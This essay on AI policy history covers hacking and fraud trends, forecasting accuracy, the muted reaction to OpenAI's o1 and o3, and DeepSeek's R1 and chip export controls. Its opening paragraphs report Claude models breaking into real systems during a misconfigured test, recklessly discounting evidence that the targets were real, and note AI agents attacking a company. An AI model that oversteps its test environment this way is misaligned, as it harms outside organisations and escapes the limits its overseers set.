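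Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by Claude models between July and September. Human error played a larger part in these. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The company found no attempt at concealment, but it judged that the models had acted recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems they attacked were real.

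On 1 December, the British institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised its hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Still, the institute had hardened the network and had not planted a way in.

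*US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* (Falkman Olsson and Edelman, 2026) compared polls that Epoch AI ran with Ipsos in June and September, and found no detectable increase in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident. This is reassuring about those three months, but it can't show whether such incidents have increased since 2023. A poll of individuals would also miss most attacks on companies and governments, the targets that worried officials.

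Safeguards on the best models may partly explain this calm, in which case it may not last. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best downloadable model six to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. People can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, so the safeguards on closed models give defenders roughly half a year to repair their software before a downloadable model has the same abilities.

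### Fraud

Criminals were already cloning voices to commit fraud before Biden signed his order. AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026) found that 17 percent of American adults had lost money to a scam. National Cybersecurity Alliance's *Cybercrime victimization climbs to record high* found that 44 percent of people had been victims of cybercrime, the highest share in five years of surveys. Romance scams rose from 22 percent of incidents in 2022 to 29 percent in 2025.

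The Alliance's director, Lisa Plaggemier, says AI lets criminals work faster and more convincingly, which is very likely true. Bruce Reed was right to worry about scammers in 2023. But people were losing money to online scams long before chatbots, and neither survey isolates AI's contribution, so it is hard to say how much of the later damage AI caused.

### How well people forecast AI's progress

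Any officials who exaggerated in 2023 how fast AI would improve were unusual. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that nearly every group had underestimated progress. The public and superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated it most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

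In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. It scored 94 percent by September of that year. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, until about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them in September 2026.

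Some forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looked at a survey about 2025 alone, in which the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent and the result was 40.7. Forecasters most underestimated progress in hacking, one of the fields that governments had named as dangerous. Their median forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was 20 percentage points too low.

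Todd's scoring covers abilities and revenue, not harm. He notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output by now. Forecasters can underestimate the models and still be right that society changes slowly.

### How each side can read this record

Defenders of the 2023 measures can cite AI models' hacking ability as evidence. Clifford argued that nobody could predict what the next models could do and that governments needed to be able to find out. Three years later, a government institute was measuring this ability, which forecasters had underestimated.

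Those who thought governments acted too soon have a better case on biology. The campaign for early rules relied heavily on warnings about engineered pandemics, but experiments on models up to mid-2025 found that they gave novices little help. Anton Leicht's worry that such warnings would damage advocates' credibility is reasonable on this evidence. The break-in at Hugging Face also fits his 2024 assumption that smaller incidents would alert people before the worst ones, although he has since largely abandoned that assumption. The break-in fits Marc Andreessen's dismissal of such fears less well.

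Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor can cite the Epoch AI polls as support, because the polls showed no obvious rise in harm to individuals as models became much better at hacking. Resilient defences would explain that result, but so would safeguards on the models or attackers who had not caught up yet, and the polls can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

AI agents have attacked a company, which campaigners for a pause see as the kind of event they warned about. Critics of the technology industry can point out that fraud was hurting people all along.

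### Whether the 2023 measures would have reduced the danger

A policy can fail to reduce a danger even when the danger is real. If Biden's order had still been in force in July 2026, officials might have learned more about what OpenAI's models could do through its reporting requirement, provided those models were above the compute threshold. But the order did not specify how companies should isolate agents during a test, and the break-in resulted from a test. Its security questions were about people stealing a model's weights, not about models breaking into other systems, as they did at Hugging Face. More testing without better containment could have created more opportunities for such an accident.

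There is a stronger case that the British institute helped. Its December results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for hacking, so the public did not have to rely on the company's word. That information reduces the danger only if somebody acts on it, for example by delaying a release or fixing vulnerable software beforehand.

In biology, the companies adopted safeguards under their own policies, though no law required them. Their 2023 promises to the White House may have encouraged OpenAI and Anthropic, but both also had commercial and legal reasons to avoid being blamed for an attack. The order's screening of synthetic DNA would make an attack harder whether or not the attacker had used AI, so its justification did not depend on forecasts of what models would do.

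The measures for frontier models were least relevant to fraud. Criminals can clone a voice with software that falls far below any compute threshold, and they have no reason to add the labels that Biden wanted on AI-generated content.

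## Why the reasoning models of late 2024 drew little policy reaction

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024 and the full model on 5 December, then announced o3 on 20 December. Specialists saw a new and remarkably effective way of improving AI, but neither model led to a law, a summit or a new institution.

### What o1 and o3 could do

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compares o1 with GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model that answered without working through the problem first:

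| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, a mathematics exam for top American high-school students | 9% | 45% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond, expert-level questions in science | 51% | 73% | 77% |
| Codeforces programming contests, rank among human competitors | 11th percentile | 62nd percentile | 89th percentile |

OpenAI also gave the science questions to people with PhDs, and o1 was the first model to outscore them. The company cautioned that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in every respect. In September, the public could use only the preview, which was much weaker than the full model at mathematics. People who compared the preview's answers with GPT-4o's strongly preferred the preview's for mathematics and data analysis, but not for some language tasks.

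o3's most surprising result was on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that most people find easy and earlier models found nearly impossible. GPT-4o had solved 5 percent. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o3 solved 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent when it used 172 times as much computation. The newsletter Obsolete reported that o3 also raised the best score on the mathematics test FrontierMath from 2 to 25 percent.

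An official who looked into these results would have found reasons for doubt. At the more expensive setting, o3 cost about $4,560 per puzzle, while ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle. OpenAI had trained o3 on some of the published example puzzles, and o3 still failed a few very easy puzzles. ARC Prize did not think o3 was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less anything people can. A few months earlier, ARC Prize had found that o1 did only modestly well on the same puzzles.

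Newer models have largely solved these tests, including FrontierMath. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) notes that the best models often come close to the maximum score on a leading test within two years of its release.

Later measurements confirm that the advance was real. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of ability. The best score on it rose by 6.5 points in the 14 months after GPT-4's release, then by 10 points in the seven months up to the full release of o1. In a newer analysis, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

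o1 may not have started the speedup. Epoch AI's index dates it to April 2024, five months before the preview, while a measure by the evaluation group METR dates it to October. Neither method can identify the month reliably, but both suggest that AI was improving faster at a time when many people thought it had stalled.

### How small the reaction was

The journalist Garrison Lovely observed in *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* (TIME, 8 January 2025) that many mainstream news sites had not mentioned o3 at all in the weeks after OpenAI announced it. He added in his newsletter that the New York Times, WIRED, the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg had all run headlines the day after the announcement suggesting that AI progress was slowing. He did not count the coverage systematically, and the announcement came on the last Friday before Christmas, which may have reduced coverage. Even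 so, o3 seems to have received much less attention than ChatGPT did.

Lovely feared that politicians would ignore progress they could not see for themselves. The Biden administration still made AI policy in its last months, issuing a national security memorandum in October 2024 and new limits on chip exports in January 2025. But Biden's executive order had called for the memorandum a year earlier, and officials were already discussing the export limits in autumn 2024, before o3.

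Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* disagrees, claiming that the debate about AI regulation would have been vastly different without GPT-4, o1 and o3. That may be true of the debate among specialists and legislators' staff, whose views can change without leading to a policy measure. However, the article does not name a decision that o1 or o3 changed.

The clearest official responses came from bodies that governments had set up around the time of the Bletchley summit. The American and British AI safety institutes tested o1 together before its full release and told OpenAI what they had found. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, they judged it largely on a par with earlier models, except in challenges involving cryptography. It solved 45 percent of the American institute's 40 hacking challenges, while the best comparison model solved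 35 percent. On the British institute's basic hacking tasks, o1 scored 36 percent and the best comparison model 46 percent. It was also behind that model in software engineering and about level with it in biology.

These results probably understated the advance. The version of o1 that the institutes received had trouble using software tools, and one of the comparison models was o1-preview, so anything the preview could already do did not count as new. But the institutes tested skills that, unlike competition mathematics, matter for security. Ministers had little reason to call an emergency meeting over the findings, so part of the silence was a reasonable response to the evidence.

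The other official response was a page in the first *International AI Safety Report*. The experts finished writing on 5 December, the day OpenAI released the full o1. Their chair, Bengio (2025), then added a note saying that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on a reasoning test that he had until recently thought was out of reach. This suggested to him that progress might stay fast or even accelerate, but there was no public information about what o3 could do outside tests. The UK government (2025) published the report on 29 January, two days after the fall in Nvidia's share price made DeepSeek's R1 famous.

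### Whether people could see the advance

Most people never asked ChatGPT the kind of question that o1 was better at answering. Someone who already got good birthday messages from a chatbot would not be much more impressed if it could also solve graduate-level chemistry problems. Lovely pointed out that ordinary users still saw chatbots miscount the letters in "strawberry".

Figures from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, support this explanation. In a post quoted by Willison (2025), Altman said that until August 2025, only 7 percent of ChatGPT's Plus subscribers, who paid $20 a month (Fast Company, 2025), and fewer than 1 percent of its free users used a reasoning model on a given day. Price alone can't explain the low figure for free users, because OpenAI had offered them a small reasoning model since the end of January. Most of them evidently didn't know about it or didn't think it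 was worth the wait.

This explains why the public was indifferent, but governments can learn about a model without millions of people using it. Claude Mythos's hacking abilities alarmed the White House in spring 2026, when only about 50 companies had access to the model. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes how officials who had dismissed AI safety worries began to consider reviewing new models before release.

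Mythos also weakens the explanation that governments ignored o3 because nobody could use it. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, almost four months after announcing it, and confirmed that this was not the version ARC Prize had tested. The delay may have reduced o3's publicity, but ChatGPT subscribers could use o1-preview on the day it came out, and it had no greater effect on policy. The eventual release of o3 did not prompt a round of policymaking either.

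Press reports that AI had "hit a wall" probably dampened the policy reaction somewhat. In November 2024, OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever said that making models bigger no longer improved them as much as it used to, and The Information and Bloomberg reported similar slowdowns at Google and Anthropic. These reports were about pretraining, but o1 and o3 had improved mainly in other ways, so the reports could be accurate even while AI progress as a whole was speeding up. A politician who read only the headlines would have missed that distinction.

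These reports appeared two months after o1-preview, which limits how much they can explain. They also reflected an existing impression that chatbots had hardly improved since GPT-4. Lovely had shared that impression and predicted in June 2024 that the next generation of models would disappoint.

### Whether politicians were in a position to act

o1-preview came out less than eight weeks before an American presidential election, and OpenAI announced o3 a month before the new president took office. An outgoing administration cannot do much about a new problem in a month, and Trump had promised to revoke Biden's order. This is a good explanation for Washington's silence about o3. It does not work for Britain, whose government had been in office only since July and had years ahead of it, or for the EU.

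Nobody organised a campaign around o1 comparable to the pause letter and the extinction statement of spring 2023. California's legislature had already passed an ambitious bill, SB 1047, when o1-preview came out, but the governor vetoed it 17 days later. The bill was the kind of finished proposal that matters so much in Kingdon's theory, but too few people saw o1 as evidence of a new problem to solve.

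Governments also had less need to improvise than in 2023. They now had institutes to test new models and a panel of experts to describe them, so officials could treat o1 as one more model for these bodies to handle. The EU also had a law that would apply to the developers of such models from August 2025, although reasoning models were making its compute threshold a less reliable guide to what a model could do.

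The international panel adapted, but slowly. In October 2025, it published the first of a series of shorter updates because AI was moving too quickly for one report a year (Bengio, 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025*). The update covered the new training methods behind reasoning models and their implications for biological weapons, hacking and human oversight.

Defenders of the 2023 measures could call the limited reaction a success, since they had wanted governments to be able to examine a new model without panicking. But examining a model is only useful if somebody is prepared to act on a bad result. The tests of o1 found nothing alarming, so they did not show whether anyone was prepared to act.

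### The comparison with DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek's R1 did cause alarm, although it was slightly less capable than o1, scoring 139 on Epoch AI's index to o1's 142, and came out a month after OpenAI announced o3. R1 showed users its full reasoning, whereas OpenAI had decided to show only a summary of o1's, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

| | ChatGPT | o1 and o3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
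| Score on Epoch AI's index | 119 (GPT-3.5) | 142 and 147 | 139 |
| Access | Anyone, on a web page | o1-preview: ChatGPT subscribers and selected developers; o3: no public access until April 2025 | Anyone, in an app or by downloading the model |
| Price to the public | Free | $20 a month for o1-preview | Free |
| Origin | United States | United States | China |
| Market shock | None at launch | None | Nvidia lost about $590 billion in value in a day |
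| Political moment | Three weeks after American midterm elections | Just before an American election, then just before a change of president | The day of Trump's inauguration, three weeks before the Paris summit |

R1 also appealed to professionals because it was cheap to use. TechRepublic's *U.K.'s International AI Safety Report Highlights Rapid AI Progress* mentions an experiment that cost more than $370 to run with o1 and less than $10 with R1.

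Unlike ChatGPT and R1, OpenAI's reasoning models were not free to everyone and did not arrive when American politicians had time to respond. Three cases are too few to show that these two conditions decide whether an advance leads to policy. R1 differed from o1 and o3 in every row of the table, so the table cannot show how much each difference mattered. If DeepSeek had been an American company, its free app might have been popular without worrying anyone in Washington.

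Google released a new version of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on 21 January 2025, the day after DeepSeek released R1. It was also a reasoning model, and people could try it free on Google's website for developers and read its reasoning. It scored 136 on Epoch AI's index, not far below R1, but caused no political stir. This suggests that free access and visible reasoning were not enough by themselves, and that DeepSeek's nationality mattered a great deal. However, a website for developers reaches far fewer people than an app that tops Apple's store, as DeepSeek's did, so reach may also explain some of the difference.

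The explanation that best fits these cases is that news of an advance can reach politicians in several ways. Their voters may be using the model, investors may panic, a rival country may have built it, or security officials may find that it is dangerous. Any of these might be enough. o1 and o3 had high test scores, but these mostly impressed people who already followed such results. This explanation would be much weaker if records showed that senior officials understood o3's importance in December 2024 and chose not to act.

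### How disappointment with GPT-5 became an argument against regulation

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after Altman compared it to a PhD-level expert in every subject. The launch went badly because technical faults made the model look worse than it was and OpenAI removed older models that people liked. Newport reports in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* that more than 4,000 users soon signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o. Goldman (2025) noted in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* that Altman, who had recently been eager to suggest that AGI was near, now said the term was not useful.

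Two days after the release, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote in a post that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" (reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct*, 2025). Sacks argued that people worried about AI had expected one model to improve itself rapidly and leave the others behind, but that five American companies were instead competing closely and kept overtaking each other. He thought this was healthy, because the outcome he feared most was an alliance of corporate and state power that used safety as an excuse for censorship. He acknowledged that the models were improving and that the situation could change.

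His colleague Sriram Krishnan was less careful and called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction "now effectively proven wrong", as quoted in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*.

Close competition is evidence against the prediction that one company would pull far ahead of the others, but it doesn't show that the technology is safe. If five companies have similar models, any of them could release a dangerous one. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Lovely that the case for worrying about AI had never depended on AGI being imminent. Most of the safety advocates Lovely interviewed had moved their forecasts slightly later over the previous year without changing their minds about regulation.

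GPT-5 was also poor evidence of a slowdown. It scored 150 on Epoch AI's index, only three points more than o3 but 24 more than GPT-4. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found large improvements on the leading tests from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and again from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Most of the second improvement had come with o1 and o3, when few people were paying attention. Transformer suggested that OpenAI could have avoided the bad headlines by naming o3 GPT-5.

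Transformer warned that GPT-5's apparent disappointment could give officials like Sacks a false sense of security, but there is little sign that it changed what they did. The administration had published its AI Action Plan two weeks before GPT-5 came out, and Sacks had opposed most AI regulation long before that. California's governor had vetoed SB 1047 soon after a real advance, and he signed the narrower SB 53 less than eight weeks after GPT-5's release.

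Sacks argued against regulation again in July 2026, when a Chinese company released Kimi K3. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), the model beat the best American ones on several tests, and Sacks warned that the United States could lose its lead unless it kept regulation light. His reasoning had changed since 2025, when he played down the danger because no model was far ahead. Both arguments could be right, but his opposition to regulation evidently did not depend on how fast AI was improving.

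## What DeepSeek's R1 showed about export controls

DeepSeek, a little-known Chinese company, released R1 on 20 January 2025. Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", and a week after the release Nvidia's shares fell by about 17 percent in a day. Investors feared that if DeepSeek could match the American leaders so cheaply, AI companies would need far fewer of Nvidia's chips. In Washington, R1 raised doubts about export controls, which are rules that require a licence to sell certain goods abroad. The United States had used them since October 2022 to keep the best AI chips out of China, but they might be useless if DeepSeek had managed without those chips.

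Both worries depended heavily on one number, a reported training cost of $5.6 million.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

The figure was for V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1, and DeepSeek had published it a month before the panic. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* gives the details. DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, and assumed a rent of $2 an hour for each chip:

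2,788,000 chip-hours × $2 = $5,576,000

At that rate, the training took about 57 days. DeepSeek was open about how little this sum covered. Gregory Allen, in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), points out that the figure excluded the hundreds of experiments before the final run. It also excluded salaries and the price of the hardware. Dario Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, estimated that 50,000 chips of this generation cost about $1 billion, or $20,000 each. At that price, 2,048 of them would have cost about $41 million, roughly seven times the reported figure. The consultancy SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had spent $1.63 billion on servers.

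In September 2025, DeepSeek reported in *Nature* that turning V3 into R1 had cost another $294,000, assuming the same rental price. That fits Amodei's guess in January that this step had been very cheap. The two sums still total less than $6 million, but both leave out the same costs.

In September 2026, three American security agencies accused DeepSeek of running organised campaigns since late 2024 to train its models on answers from American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). They said the $5.6 million figure also left out the cost of that data. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's development. Allen had already thought the evidence of distillation quite strong in early 2025, because DeepSeek's models often called themselves ChatGPT when users asked what they were. This clue is weaker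 than it looks, because a model could also pick up that habit from ChatGPT's answers on ordinary web pages.

The $5.6 million is more fairly compared with the cost of another final training run than with the billions that American companies were spending on data centres, which was a common comparison. GPT-4 reportedly cost $60 million, and Amodei said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions. V3 was therefore something like five to ten times cheaper than its American rivals. That is impressive, but it is not a reason to think that chips had stopped mattering.

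### The chips DeepSeek could buy

Developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once. The chips constantly exchange results, so the speed of the connections between them matters as well as the speed of each chip. The October 2022 controls restricted chips that exceeded thresholds for both speeds. This stopped Nvidia from selling its best chip, the A100, and its upcoming successor, the H100, to China. American officials assumed that Chinese customers would have to settle for a chip from 2017, and that Nvidia would need years to design a new one for them.

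The US officials who wrote the export controls didn't know that Nvidia could alter a finished chip. Nvidia's chips contain electrical fuses, which it can blow to switch off faulty parts. According to CSIS, Nvidia blew fuses on the A100 to slow its connections to other chips to just below the export threshold, left its processing power unchanged, and sold the result as the A800. The H800, a similar version of the H100, needed only minor redesign. Former officials told CSIS that the administration understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not ban the two chips until October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China in the year before the ban exceeded $9 billion, although that includes chips with little use in AI.

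| Nvidia chip | How it differed | Sale to China as of January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nvidia's best AI chip until the H100 | Illegal since October 2022 |
| H100 | Successor to the A100 | Never legal |
| A800 and H800 | Nearly as good as the A100 and H100, but with slower connections | Legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | Less efficient for training, more efficient for running finished models | Legal |

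While the H800 was legal, Chinese companies had little reason to smuggle anything better. Large-scale smuggling of H100s was under way by early 2024. That summer, journalists at The Information spoke to people in eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of sales worth more than $100 million. In its final week, the Biden administration published another rule covering chip sales to much of the world, too late to affect R1.

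### Whether scarcity made Chinese companies better

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published nine days after R1's release, argued that the controls might be speeding up China's AI progress. American engineers could solve problems by adding chips, so they had less reason to use them efficiently than Chinese engineers, who couldn't add chips and found better methods.

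Some of DeepSeek's work supports this directly. *DeepSeek* (2025) collects the views of several experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, compiled by its president, Michael Froman. One of them, Sebastian Elbaum, noted that DeepSeek's engineers had programmed their chips at an unusually low level to get around slow data transfer. Nvidia had slowed the transfer to satisfy the American rules. An analyst quoted in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) said that Chinese developers had since made attention, the calculation by which a model relates each piece of text to the others, about ten times simpler because they didn't have the resources for the wasteful version.

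Brookings also mentioned two older weaknesses in the controls. Chips were available on the black market, and Chinese companies could easily use chips in other countries over the internet. Its most serious worry was that China would eventually make its own advanced chips, and its companies would then have plenty of computing power as well as the efficient methods they had learned without it.

Allen replied that every AI company already had a huge financial incentive to save computing power. High-Flyer was obsessed with efficient computing before the controls because it traded shares at high speed. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American companies could apply them to many more chips. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) adds that nobody thinks Meta or OpenAI would benefit from giving up 90 percent of their computing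 power.

It is hard to tell whether export controls helped DeepSeek produce R1. The shortage of chips probably changed what its engineers worked on, but that doesn't mean they would have achieved less with more chips. The claim that the controls failed to prevent an excellent Chinese model is much easier to defend.

### Why the controls might have needed more time

If DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, it used chips that Nvidia had been allowed to sell to China for a year. On this view, R1 was a delayed result of the loophole in the first controls, so it was a poor test of the rules that replaced them.

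The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, dates the full controls to October 2023 and notes that a new generation of chips takes two to three years to develop and deliver. The best chip China could buy legally would stay about the same while those available elsewhere improved, and the chips Chinese companies had stockpiled would age. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that money had never been a problem for the company but that "bans on shipments of advanced chips" were. CSIS also cites his remark that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power to get the same result.

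Allen thought the controls should be judged by comparing China with how it would have fared without them. Before 2022, its leading companies were spending nearly as much on data centres as American ones, so without the controls China might already have been ahead. Nvidia was also able to sell every AI chip it could obtain, so each one sold in China would have meant one fewer for a customer elsewhere, usually an American one.

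Amodei expected AI that was smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips. He argued that export controls would never stop China from getting a few tens of thousands of chips but might stop it from getting millions, because smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade much more easily than $10 billion or $100 billion. He and the Foundation for American Innovation both wanted the government to ban H20 exports to China as well, and the foundation also asked for controls on remote access and better enforcement. Amodei runs one of DeepSeek's competitors and would gain from such rules.

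A supporter of export controls can excuse any Chinese success by saying the controls need more time. Amodei's version of this argument is easier to check than most because he gave dates.

### Whether R1 was on the expected trend

Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling by a factor of about four a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before he wrote, so an equally good model should by then have cost three to four times less. He thought V3 was enough worse than Sonnet to account for another factor of two. Together, these factors meant that a cost about eight times lower would have been normal. If Sonnet had cost $40 million, for example, the expected cost of V3 would have been $5 million, slightly less than DeepSeek reported.

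The result depends on rough inputs. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms alone cut costs by a factor of three a year. If we use that rate instead and assume that V3 matched Sonnet after nine months, the predicted cost is about $17 million, three times what DeepSeek reported. V3 was therefore somewhere between an ordinary and a moderately large step. Even with these less favourable inputs, it was not the hundredfold saving that the headlines implied.

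Specialists were surprised that a Chinese company was the first to demonstrate such a saving, as Allen and Amodei both said. But if someone was going to train a model this cheaply around the end of 2024 anyway, its cost is very weak evidence about whether export controls work.

The trend also undermines the reasoning behind the fall in Nvidia's shares, because companies have tended to buy more AI as a given level of capability gets cheaper. According to CSIS, the price of renting H100 chips on Amazon's cloud service rose after R1 came out, and the four largest American buyers of AI chips announced 2025 spending almost 50 percent above the previous year's record. Nvidia's share price had mostly recovered by March.

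Amodei, Allen and the Foundation for American Innovation all accepted that R1 was roughly on trend and still wanted stricter controls. But falling costs limit what controls can achieve. By Amodei's figure for how fast they fall, a country with a quarter of America's computing power could train any given model about one year later, and a country with a sixteenth of it about two years later. Michael Horowitz, another of the experts in Froman's collection, said that export controls "generally just buy you time". The Foundation for American Innovation itself expected hundreds of open models as good as those of 2024 to spread whatever governments did. The case for controls therefore depends on how much a delay of a year or two matters. Amodei thought it mattered a great deal, because the leading country might use AI to build better AI and make a temporary lead permanent.

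### Which chips DeepSeek used

DeepSeek had a motive to conceal any H100s, since admitting to them would have meant admitting to breaking American law. The best evidence that it told the truth about V3's chips is that many of the model's improvements make sense mainly for chips with slow connections between them, as the analyst Ben Thompson observed. DeepSeek's engineers would have had little reason to make those improvements if they had been training on H100s.

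SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous sources, reported that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s, 30,000 H20s and 10,000 older A100s. Some Chinese media claimed that DeepSeek had trained R1 on H100s, though DeepSeek reported in *Nature* that it used H800s. Nvidia said DeepSeek's work complied fully with the controls. If SemiAnalysis was right, the H100s had almost certainly reached DeepSeek illegally, but most of the chips were legal when Nvidia sold them.

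This evidence mostly supports the view that R1 reflected a loophole in the export controls. But V3, the model R1 was built on, needed only 2,048 chips for training. No realistic system of controls could keep that few chips out of a country the size of China, so R1 could not have shown whether controls can stop a project that needs a million chips.

Later evidence about smuggling is more troubling for Amodei's argument. According to a ChinaTechNews commentary, *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), Chinese companies and the Chinese military had obtained $10 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips. Amodei had thought that amount would be hard to hide. It would buy half a million chips at $20,000 each, or fewer of the newer, more expensive models. If the figure is correct, smugglers moved far more than the tens of thousands of chips he was prepared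 to tolerate, but fewer than the millions he feared.

### Chip shortages after R1

When R1 made DeepSeek famous, the company suffered widespread outages and had to stop accepting new users for a time. It blamed cyberattacks. Allen thought it had run out of computing power, a shortage that export controls could help cause. Training V3 took a couple of thousand chips, but serving tens of millions of people takes many more.

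DeepSeek's planned successor to R1 then ran late. An opinion piece republished by Citizen Power Initiatives for China attributes the delay to American export rules, a shortage of chips, and the Chinese government's pressure on the country's leading companies to use Huawei's chips.

By November 2026, the United States had just restricted Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres, and OpenAI and Anthropic had made their models harder to distil. That month, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot, the Beijing company behind Kimi, expected the usual six months between its major releases to become twelve or more if it lost all its overseas computing. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported delays to the next flagship model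 from Z.AI, another Chinese developer.

Almost two years after R1, Chinese developers still needed American chips despite their frugal methods. Remote access, one of the weaknesses that Brookings and the Foundation for American Innovation had both identified in January 2025, had stayed open for most of that time, according to the same reports. The new restrictions may also have the long-run effect that Brookings feared. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) said the restrictions gave Beijing another reason to speed up the development of its own chips.

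### The gap between Chinese and American models

Chinese models should have fallen further behind after 2025 if export controls were taking effect with a delay, or caught up if scarcity was making Chinese companies better. By the autumn of 2026, neither had clearly happened, judging by how many months Chinese models lagged.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the American AI safety institute, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026). The tests that DeepSeek chose to publish implied a gap of about two months. CAISI's estimate deserves more weight, even though CAISI is an American government body. It committed to its tests before seeing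 the results, and some of them were not public, so developers could not have trained their models on those answers.

The gap between American and Chinese AI looked smallest in July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Until then, American policymakers and AI leaders had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed in *On Kimi K3*, estimating that the model was at least four months behind and more probably six. The British and American institutes jointly tested K3's hacking skills and found them well below those of the latest leading models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

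Percentage estimates show the gap between US and Chinese AI narrowing much faster. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). State-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 percent in October. These figures are hard to interpret because scores bunch together near the top of any test that the best models have almost solved.

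Measuring a model's lag in months can also understate it, because AI has improved faster since 2024. A model that is seven months behind now lacks more than one that was seven months behind in 2023. Mowshowitz made this point about Kimi K3, remarking that "the months are denser now" although the gap had fewer of them.

Distillation further complicates the comparison. A company that distils American models can stay close behind them with fewer chips, but it depends on others to build those models first. If the American agencies are right about how much Chinese developers relied on distillation, the narrow gap partly reflects access to American models and is weaker evidence of what those developers could do alone.

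The restrictions of late 2026 should be a better test of export controls than R1 was. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the gap might widen to as much as nine months. If Chinese companies lose their overseas chips and still keep pace through 2027, it will be very hard to argue that the controls only needed more time. If they fall behind, it may be unclear whether the loss of chips or the crackdown on distillation was the cause, because the two came at almost the same time.

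## What governments did after DeepSeek's R1

Many American politicians commented on R1 in late January 2025, and most used it to support something they already wanted. President Trump called DeepSeek's rise "a wake-up call for our industries" on the day Nvidia's shares fell, according to Fortune (2025). But when a reporter asked whether DeepSeek threatened national security, he said no and called cheaper AI "a very good development", as quoted by the Internet Governance Project, a research group critical of technology restrictions on China.

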